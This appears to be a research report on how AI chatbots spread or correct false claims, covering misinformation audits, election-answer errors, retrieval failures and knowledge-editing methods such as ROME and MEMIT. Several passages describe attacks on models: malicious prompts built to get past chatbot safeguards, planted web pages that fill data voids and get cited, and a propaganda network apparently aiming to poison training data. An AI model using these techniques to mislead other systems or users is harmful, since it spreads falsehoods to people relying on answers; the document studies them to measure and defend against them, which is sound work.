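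Each audit uses ten false claims, which beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* traces to NewsGuard's own database. As Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains, NewsGuard asks about every claim in three ways. For the hydroxychloroquine claim, the prompts might look like this:

| Prompt | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Does hydroxychloroquine work against COVID-19?" |
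| Leading | "Why does hydroxychloroquine work so well against COVID-19?" |
| Malicious | "Write a post telling patients that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19." |

A third of the prompts are malicious, meaning that they imitate someone who wants to produce misinformation and try to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The overall rate counts failures to refuse these requests along with failures to inform honest users. Updating the model's knowledge would help honest users, but a model can still write a post promoting a false claim even when it has the information that the claim is false.

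As the rate rose from 18% to 35%, chatbots also stopped declining prompts. In August 2024 they declined 31%, often because the topic was sensitive or fell after their knowledge cutoff, but a year later they declined none. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites, some of which propagandists had set up for chatbots to find. Google had been especially cautious with Gemini, which declined 90 of 100 questions when the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested it before the British general election of July 2024.

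| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year, chatbots repeated more false claims and also debunked more of them. Even among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on what they did after a refusal. A refusal served them better than a false answer if they went on to a health agency's website, but may not have if they went back to the post that started the rumour.

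Ten claims is a small sample, and one claim that fools every chatbot adds ten percentage points to the overall rate. In June 2025, NewsGuard (2025) found false information in 94 of 330 responses, or 28%. The rate fell to 20% in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and then rose to 35% in August. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported a rise of two points. The models can't have changed that much from month to month, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the variation.

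The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same 11 again in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate. These figures show no clear trend since mid-2025.

Differences between chatbots are larger than the changes over time. In August 2025, the share of false answers was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection AI's Pi (Euronews, 2025). Each figure is based on about 30 answers, so Claude's 10% is three false answers. Results also vary by language. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, in which chatbots repeated the claim or declined to answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

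### Stale answers before the 2026 midterms

Voters also need to know deadlines and rules, where the usual danger is an answer that was once correct but no longer is. De la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots with web search switched on about voting procedures as well as rumours. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 6% were outdated and another 6% were wrong in some other way. Most of the rest left out something a voter would need.

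Many of the outdated answers missed little-publicized changes in the law. Arizona voters in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that didn't match, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a postal ballot. All six models got this wrong in English, Spanish or both. The models refuted a famous fraud theory nine times out of ten but could miss a rule change that had been public for months, probably because far fewer pages discuss the change.

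The answers also depended on how the question was worded. Utah asks postal voters for four identifying digits but can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the fallback.

Closer to election day, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report on the study, says that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question, and Claude and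 Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

In October, *The Washington Post* gave chatbots a harder task, asking them for voter guides tailored to particular addresses. The newspaper reviewed 3,000 guides, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so they gave the right district in about 41% of cases. Much of the false information came from other AI-generated websites. Relatively few people were exposed to it, since only 8% of voters told the Pew Research Center in late October that they had used a chatbot to look up election information.

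Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported a much higher error rate in May. Nearly 36% of the election answers it examined contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a study that put 3,136 prompts on politics, health, the economy and other news to four chatbots. The claim that 90% of election answers were flawed counts political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors, so it isn't an accuracy figure.

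AI judges graded the 12,542 answers. Forum AI had first adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is larger than the 9% error rate the judges gave ChatGPT, so the error rates, especially the low ones, could be quite inaccurate. The judges also counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained a single wrong detail, such as a share price off by a few dollars, so a long answer had more chances to fail than a short one, even if both correctly rejected a false claim.

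### Why the figures differ so much

The results for ChatGPT and Claude reverse from one audit to another.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating a false claim | 40% | 10% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Any factual error | 9% | 41% |
| ISD, June 2026 | An incomplete, outdated or inaccurate answer about voting, in English | 11% | 36% |
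| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated voting information | about 10% | about 33% |

New versions of both chatbots came out between the first audit and the others, which may explain part of the reversal. But the audits also measure different abilities. A chatbot can be good at recognising propaganda and still often get dates wrong, so a provider that chose a model based on NewsGuard's ranking might find that it handles a changed deadline badly.

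The choice of claims matters at least as much. ISD tested chatbots on well-known controversies, NPR on narratives with published fact-checks, and Full Fact on claims just before it published anything about them. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who co-wrote the study of fact-checks around the 2022 midterms. The working paper found that AI tools are wrong more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which is usually the case for a new rumour until the first fact-checks appear.

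Chatbots can become much less accurate about recent news when a question contains a false detail. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. Models that scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% when the questions included a subtly false detail. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These were altered details of real events, which are harder to spot than a claim that fact-checkers have already named and refuted. Still, the questions resemble those people ask a chatbot about a rumour they half-remember.

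Audits also differ in which product they test. ISD chose the default free models because most voters would use those, and queried five of the six through the programming interface. ISD acknowledges that the consumer apps may add system prompts and election safeguards that the interface lacks. If they do, the published rates are too high for ordinary users and about right for developers who build on the model without these additions. Audits also go out of date quickly. For example, ISD tested GPT-5.5 three months before GPT-6 Astra came out.

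Web search makes the largest measured difference. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% on five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%. ISD saw a similar pattern without disabling search. Only about a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, probably because the model had not searched. Making search available is therefore not enough if the model does not use it. Over 70% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues analysed came from failing to find the relevant page or retrieving the wrong one. When a model retrieved a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer.

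## How well does retrieval deliver a correction?

Web search fixes most of a model's out-of-date answers, but a correction can be online and still not reach the answer. In a test on facts that had changed since training, search raised the share of claims that models judged correctly by 27 to 42 percentage points. Most of the remaining outdated answers came when models had not opened any of the pages they found. Search helps least in the first hours of a rumour, when only the false claim is online. A provider can avoid some of these problems by giving the model the correction directly, but only for claims the provider already knows about.

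### From publication to answer

If a regulator finds that hydroxychloroquine does not help hospital patients with COVID-19, seven things have to go right before a chatbot's answer reflects the finding.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Published | No large trial has reported yet, so there is nothing to find |
| Indexed | The search engine has not added the page to its index, or the site blocks the software that collects pages |
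| Searched for | The model answers from memory, or searches for "hydroxychloroquine COVID benefits" |
| Ranked | Older, favourable articles fill the first page of results |
| Opened | The model answers from the result list without opening the regulator's page |
| Read | The model opens the page but misses that the finding concerns hospital patients |
| Weighed | The model has the finding in its context and still repeats what it learned in training |

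If each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the correction would reach only $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ of answers. Real failures are probably not independent, since a page on an obscure site is likely both to be indexed late and to rank low. But a system in which every step works fairly well could still miss many corrections.

### When only the false claim is online

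After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people online blamed left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name returned the false claims. Researchers call such a gap in reliable content a data void. Search engines can make the problem worse because they favour recent pages.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how easily a false page can fill the gap. They give the example of a parent who asks whether an invented supplement is safe for a child, when every page about it comes from someone who wants to sell it. They set up 56 data voids, published one page in each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. Their page appeared in 31% of responses. Sceptical questions reduced this only slightly, and they found no large difference between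 the chatbots.

The rate depended heavily on indexing. It was 42.3% for pages on sites that search engines already covered or that the team had submitted to them, so it must have been below 31% for pages that search engines had to find on their own. Genuine corrections face the same obstacle. If a small election office posts one on a new website, chatbots may not find it when voters most need it.

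The 31% counts every response that used, cited or linked to the planted page, including those that doubted it, so it is not the rate at which chatbots endorsed a falsehood. But only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning, so most users would have had no sign that the answer relied on a single unverified page.

People disagree about whether governments exploit this successfully. Most of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, says that the French agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of the sites in February 2024, and that they published more than 3.6 million articles that year. The sites apparently aimed to get into the training data of language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025),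 the network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself.

The evidence that this works comes mainly from NewsGuard. In March 2025, it reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, NewsGuard found six of ten chatbots repeating an invented story that Moldova's parliamentary speaker had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

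In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result from the March report. They put 13 prompts about the network's claims to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise the March report for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

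The ten narrowly worded prompts produced 320 responses, 34 of which cited sites in the Pravda network. The other three prompts, about widely debunked claims, produced 96 responses, none of which cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited these sites because they found little else. They argue that if the network had shifted the models' answers generally, its sites should have appeared in responses to all kinds of prompts.

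This is fairly good evidence that publishing millions of articles had not changed answers on well-covered topics, although the researchers tested on a single day in April 2025 and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Copilot. It is weaker evidence that the network is harmless, because someone can fill a data void on purpose, as Guerra and colleagues did with one page. The narrow prompts also covered details too obscure for anyone to have debunked, and a new rumour is similarly unlikely to have been debunked on its first day.

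Providers can exclude known propaganda sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data, and a search tool could leave them out of its results. This would not stop a rumour that starts on ordinary social media accounts. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. Such a warning seems more promising for breaking news, because a chatbot doesn't need a verdict to say that no reliable source has confirmed a story.

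Hydroxychloroquine was a different problem. In April 2020 a search would have found plenty of pages about it, but the model would have had to recognise how weak the studies were.

### Finding the right page

Once a correction is online and indexed, the model still has to find it. In Suzgun and colleagues' test of chatbots on same-day BBC news, most errors arose at this step, even though the BBC is one of the easiest sources to find. They expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent outlets. They also note that some companies are allowed to crawl the BBC's site more freely than others, which gives their chatbots an advantage. A fact-checker that blocks AI companies' crawlers may therefore keep its corrections out of their chatbots' answers.

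Every model did worst on questions in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, against 89–91% for the other languages. When they answered in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. A model could similarly miss a correction from an Indian fact-checker if it relies on an English page that doesn't mention the claim. But searching across languages can also help. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that when a conspiracy theory had been debunked only in Turkish, a chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him.

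The effect of poor sources on the answer is harder to measure. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled the model, or the narratives it failed on may have had less reliable coverage, which would explain both the citations and the errors.

### Answering without opening the page

A search gives the model a list of page titles, each with a few lines of text called a snippet. The model can answer from these or open a page. In one example from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a model had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The date in the prompt was 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

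To find out how common this is, Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any of the models they tested. The facts included 62 changes to FDA drug labels, 52 financial facts about companies, 47 athletes' transfers and 43 deaths. The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, with OpenAI's own web search. Then they gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the same ten results for each fact, always including a page with the current answer.

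Without search, the models judged between 46% and 58% of claims correctly, which is close to chance. With the fixed list, this rose to between 77% and 94%, and Luna with its own search reached 97.5%. These figures exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

Models differed widely in how often they opened pages. Given the same fixed list of results, gpt-oss-120b answered from snippets alone in 2.6% of search episodes and qwen3-8b in 76%. Luna did so in 9.9% of episodes with the fixed list but in 53.6% with its own search, so the behavior seems to depend on the search tool as well as the model.

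| How the model used the fixed list | Share of answers that were stale |
|---|---|
| Read only the snippets | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% |

These rates combine all seven configurations, so part of the gap probably reflects differences between models. Qwen3-8b, which opened pages least often, was also the smallest model and the least accurate on open questions. A separate experiment with 50 sports claims gives better evidence that access to the page matters. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page itself, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening any page. When it was given the same page in its prompt, it never endorsed the outdated claim. For gpt-oss-20b, errors fell from 11 in 47 to 1 in 50, but for qwen3-8b they fell only from 16 in 49 to 8 in 49.

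Snippets are more useful for some facts than others. They included the new club for 72% of the transfers and the old club for 70%, so a model often received both. For the drug-label changes, the snippets contained the current information only 8% of the time. A snippet has room for a headline like "FDA revokes authorisation" but not for the reasons or the exception for patients already taking the drug.

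Links give users some protection against stale answers. When models gave a stale answer to an open question and cited a source for it, the cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so a user who followed the link would probably have found the correction. But when the researchers gave models a fact sheet with one outdated line and asked only for citations, the models failed to point out the outdated line between 6% and 66% of the time. A chatbot asked to add references to a leaflet that recommends hydroxychloroquine could similarly do so without mentioning that the recommendation is wrong.

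Real conversations may produce more errors, because most of the test prompts required a fixed form of answer that included "cannot verify" as an option. In a check without search, adding this requirement reduced Luna's endorsements of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. How the results carry over to debunked claims is less clear. People actively promote false claims, whereas nobody has a motive to keep publishing pages that put a footballer at his old club. On the other hand, a fact-check names the false claim and refutes it, which a footballer's updated biography doesn't do.

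One partial remedy is to repeat the user's question after each page the model opens. In a rerun of 157 failed fact-sheet checks, this recovered 41, or 26%. Caulfield recommends a similar step to users, asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and says the second answer is usually better.

### When the page contradicts what the model learned

Some models still give the old answer even with the right page in their input. Walters and colleagues investigated this by examining the internal processing of three open-weight models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the scores that determine the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the final scoring step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly which word would score highest if processing stopped there.

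The researchers compared the scores that models gave a player's old and new clubs, with and without the player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. For Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, adding the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of qwen3-8b by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, and the model answered correctly. When qwen3-8b got a transfer wrong, the new club typically scored higher in the upper layers until the order reversed near the end. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b, but in gemma-4-31b the old club scored higher throughout.

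The page therefore raised the new club's score even in the failures, but the old club's score fell much less than in the successes, or did not fall at all. Every prompt in this experiment also contained a line stating the old club, so the conflict was partly between two statements in the context. This resembles a conversation in which the user repeats the false claim more than one in which the model relies on memory alone. The researchers also only observed the layers, and would have to intervene in them to show that the late reversal causes the error.

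Sun, Shang and colleagues studied the conflict between memory and evidence more directly in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026). They asked seven models repeatedly, without evidence, whether each claim was true, and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. Where the model was wrong, they then showed it correct evidence. Where it was right, they showed it misleading evidence that GPT-4o had written by altering the real evidence.

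The correction rate $CR$ is the share of wrong verdicts that the correct evidence fixed. The persistence rate $PR$ is the share of right verdicts that survived the misleading evidence. Their difference from each other matters less than the margin,

$$CR - (1 - PR) = CR + PR - 1,$$

which is positive if correct evidence fixes errors more often than misleading evidence causes them.

| Model | Confident errors fixed, ordinary claims | Confident errors fixed, new events | Margin, ordinary claims |
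|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 47% | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 29% | +0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 24% | −0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 91% | −0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 28% | −0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 54% | −0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 95% | −0.66 |

In every model, correct evidence fixed fewer than half of the confident errors about ordinary claims, and only two models had a positive margin. Several models accepted evidence about events after their training cutoff much more readily. This fits the idea that a false claim is harder to correct if it circulated before the cutoff than if the model has never encountered it. However, all the new-event claims were true, so the test did not measure whether models accept evidence that an event did not happen, which debunking often requires.

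These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the results improve with size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a margin of +0.50, compared with −0.66 for the 8-billion version. Luna's 97.5% accuracy on changed facts also suggests that newer models are much better at using evidence, though Luna's test included no deliberately misleading pages.

Sun and colleagues propose a way to choose between memory and evidence. The software asks the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, and measures how much the probability $p$ of answering "true" varies in each case:

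$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the bars denote averages over the repeated runs. The result is zero when all the runs agree. The software normally uses the answer given with the evidence, but switches to the answer from memory if that is more stable by a set amount. Over an equal mix of correct and misleading evidence, six models reached an overall accuracy of 57–63%. Simply following the evidence every time would score about 50%, so the gain is modest. The method also ignores something a provider usually knows, which is who published the page.

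A model trained to follow evidence more closely should accept a correction more easily, but it should also be easier to mislead with a planted page. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained small models to use search from the beginning of pretraining. These models answered more factual questions correctly than comparable models and adjusted their answers more readily to the evidence they received, even when that evidence contradicted established facts.

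### Searching a database of verdicts

A provider can reduce the risk from bad pages by having the model search a collection of published fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, built such a collection from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Their collection contained 24,451 summaries of articles published between 2007 and October 2024. They then asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's ratings for more than 6,000 of the claims.

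They scored the models by macro F1. For any one rating, such as "False", precision $P$ is the share of the claims to which the model gave that rating that PolitiFact also rated "False". Recall $R$ is the share of PolitiFact's "False" claims that the model identified. The F1 score combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so that rare ratings count as much as common ones. This penalises lazy answers. PolitiFact rated 31% of the test claims "False", so a model that always answered "False" would be right 31% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only 0.08.

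| What GPT-4o could use | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.26 |
| Its own web search | 0.76 |
| The nine most similar PolitiFact summaries | 0.90 |
| Its own web search and six summaries | 0.92 |

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. These scores probably make them look worse than they would seem to a user. "Pants on Fire" means a claim is false and ridiculous, so a model that called such a claim "False" would be marked wrong despite correctly rejecting it. Even GPT-4o with search and summaries gave the "Pants on Fire" rating to only 64% of the claims that should have received it, although it was right every time it used the rating.

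Web search helped some models much more than others. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.23 to 0.57, while the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which hardly ever cited a page, fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Source quality was not the main problem, since nearly 99% of the sources that the search models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, according to Stanford's research summary *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Models with extra reasoning scored only 0.06 higher on average than their standard versions.

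The 0.90 overstates how well the model can fact-check. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among those supplied 96–98% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its rating. Some of the benefit of web search probably also came from copying verdicts, since GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers.

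The result is still useful because keeping a model current requires this sort of copying, and even models from 2024 could reliably pass on a verdict once they had it. But it is little evidence of how models handle claims that nobody has checked, and fact-checkers had covered fewer than half of the false or misleading stories in the study of the 2022 midterms. The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because DeVerna and colleagues looked up each claim in PolitiFact's own wording, together with the name of the person who made it. A user who asks "is that malaria pill any good for covid?" gives the software much less to match.

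The models were also poor at detecting when the database had no relevant verdict. They were instructed to answer "not enough information" if the summaries did not fit the claim. They gave this answer for about a tenth of claims, often when the right summary was present, and they often rated the claim when it was missing. Given a new rumour, such a system could apply the verdict on a similar but different claim. A provider could test for this by removing each claim's own summary from the database and repeating the query. The software could also reject weak matches before they reach the model.

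### Notices in the system prompt

The simplest way to supply a correction is to write it into the system prompt. The model then does not need to search, and no page has to be indexed first. Anthropic has used Claude's system prompts to explain that it had suspended two models and to replace the number of a helpline that had closed. A correction can take effect as soon as the provider releases the new prompt, so most of the delay is likely to come from deciding what to write.

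Models don't always follow such a notice. The closest evidence comes from *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, which tested several ways of stating a new fact in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer 61% of the time when the prompt stated the fact in a single sentence beginning "Imagine that". Rewording the question lowered this to 34%. Adding examples chosen for each question raised the two figures to 89% and 81%.

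A real notice would probably work considerably better with a current model than this test suggests. The test used small models and invented facts that a model should reject, such as Spanish being the official language of Brazil. The phrase "Imagine that" also sounds like an invitation to pretend. A provider can instead state which body reached the verdict, when and why. Still, the weak results on reworded questions are a reason to test a notice against many phrasings of a question before relying on it.

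A notice about hydroxychloroquine might read: "In June 2020, the RECOVERY trial found that hydroxychloroquine does not help hospital patients with COVID-19. It remains a treatment for lupus and malaria." The second sentence is meant to protect lupus patients from a model that applies the correction too widely. The notice might also need to mention the brand name Plaquenil, and each such addition makes it longer.

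A few dozen notices fit easily in a prompt, but a full archive of fact-checks would not. At 100 tokens each, PolitiFact's 24,451 summaries would be about 2.4 million tokens, more than two and a half times the longest input GPT-6 Astra accepts. Longer prompts can also work less well. *Dynamic Retriever* cites earlier research in which the first few relevant examples helped substantially, while further ones added little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

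Notices therefore suit a small number of serious claims that are spreading quickly. For other claims, it makes more sense to keep the notices in a database and add one to the context only when a question calls for it, much as DeVerna and colleagues did with PolitiFact's summaries. This again risks retrieving the wrong notice or missing the right one. To reach developers who use the programming interface, the provider would have to offer them the database too.

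## Can a correction be edited into the model's weights?

Researchers can rewrite one fact in a model's weights in a few seconds, and in 2026 they kept models working through 10,000 or more successive edits. The methods work best when a short new answer replaces a short old one, but most debunked claims don't take that form. An edit about hydroxychloroquine would probably correct the model's answer to a direct question about the drug, but it could also disturb its answers about lupus. If a claim describes an invented event, there is no true answer to replace the false one.

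### Where a model recalls a fact

The best-known editing methods find the weights a model uses to recall a fact and change only those, an approach called locate-then-edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the first such methods, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

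A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention part copies information between tokens and a feed-forward part processes each token on its own. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each of 1,000 true statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If this made the right answer more likely, the vector carried information about the fact.

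On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. The researchers concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found much the same location in newer models, including some that don't generate text from left to right. They also confirmed an earlier finding that the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect are not always the best ones to edit, so they chose which layers to edit by trial.

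### How ROME rewrites one fact

A feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. ROME treats this as a lookup in which the key $k$ identifies the subject and the value $v = Wk$ carries facts about it. To change the fact $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, ROME alters $W$ so that the subject's key produces a different value.

To get the key $k_*$, ROME feeds the model the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the vectors at the name's last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the chosen prompt with $o^*$. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "hydroxychloroquine is a", so that the drug remains a drug. The new matrix is

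$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the desired value and the value the old matrix gives. The matrix $C = KK^{T}$ summarises the keys $K$ from a sample of Wikipedia text, and steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. The update is a rank-one matrix (a column multiplied by a row), and it makes $\hat W k_*$ exactly equal to $v_*$.

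The formula also determines what happens to everything else. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat W k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction measures how closely $k$ resembles the edited key $k_*$. If it is 0, the other subject is unaffected, and if it is 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of the change. If $k$ is almost identical to $k_*$, it receives nearly all of the change.

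### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts in one calculation. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, but ROME insists on the exact new value while MEMIT accepts small errors. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ the gaps between the desired and existing values, MEMIT's update is

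$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}.$$

$C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$ and is multiplied by a factor that is typically 15,000. A larger factor protects existing knowledge better but makes the new facts harder to insert. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The first edited layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer closes the rest.

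After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of rewordings. On similar questions about other subjects, the true answer was more likely than the inserted one 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. These figures come from CounterFact, a collection of false statements that researchers use to test editing. An edit passes if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one, so a model that gave "ineffective" a probability of 2% and "effective" 1% would pass even if it generated a different answer.

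AlphaEdit adds stronger protection for existing facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$. If an update satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the edited layer gives the same output as before for every one of those keys. To achieve this, the researchers find the directions that the protected keys hardly use, collect them as the columns of $\hat U$, and form the projection matrix $P = \hat U\hat U^{T}$. Multiplying an update by $P$ removes everything outside those directions. The full update is

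$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix $I$ keeps the change small. The protection is only approximate in practice, because the keys use almost every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use it, is below 0.01.

They tested the methods with 2,000 edits in sequence on the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3.

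| CounterFact, after 2,000 edits | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | True answer preferred for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50% in the last column. ROME and MEMIT had fallen to that level, and AlphaEdit's score was less than half as far above 50% as the unedited model's.

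### Hydroxychloroquine as an edit

The claim fits the format if the subject is "hydroxychloroquine", the prompt is "As a treatment for COVID-19, hydroxychloroquine is", the old object is "effective" and the new one is "ineffective". ROME would very probably succeed on this prompt.

The key depends almost entirely on the subject. Hydroxychloroquine has nearly the same key in a question about lupus as in one about COVID-19, so the altered value enters both answers. ROME's penalty covers only the completion of "hydroxychloroquine is a", and nothing in the calculation stops the model from completing "As a treatment for lupus, hydroxychloroquine is" with "ineffective" as well. AlphaEdit's projection can't separately protect the fact that the drug treats lupus, because that fact shares a key with the one being changed. CounterFact would not reveal the damage, since its locality questions concern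 other subjects, so a provider would have to write its own questions about lupus and malaria.

The edit may also fail to affect some relevant prompts. "Plaquenil", a brand name for hydroxychloroquine, probably has a different key, and "Which drugs work against COVID-19?" doesn't mention the drug. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. One debunked claim could easily require ten edits, not counting any for advice that depends on it.

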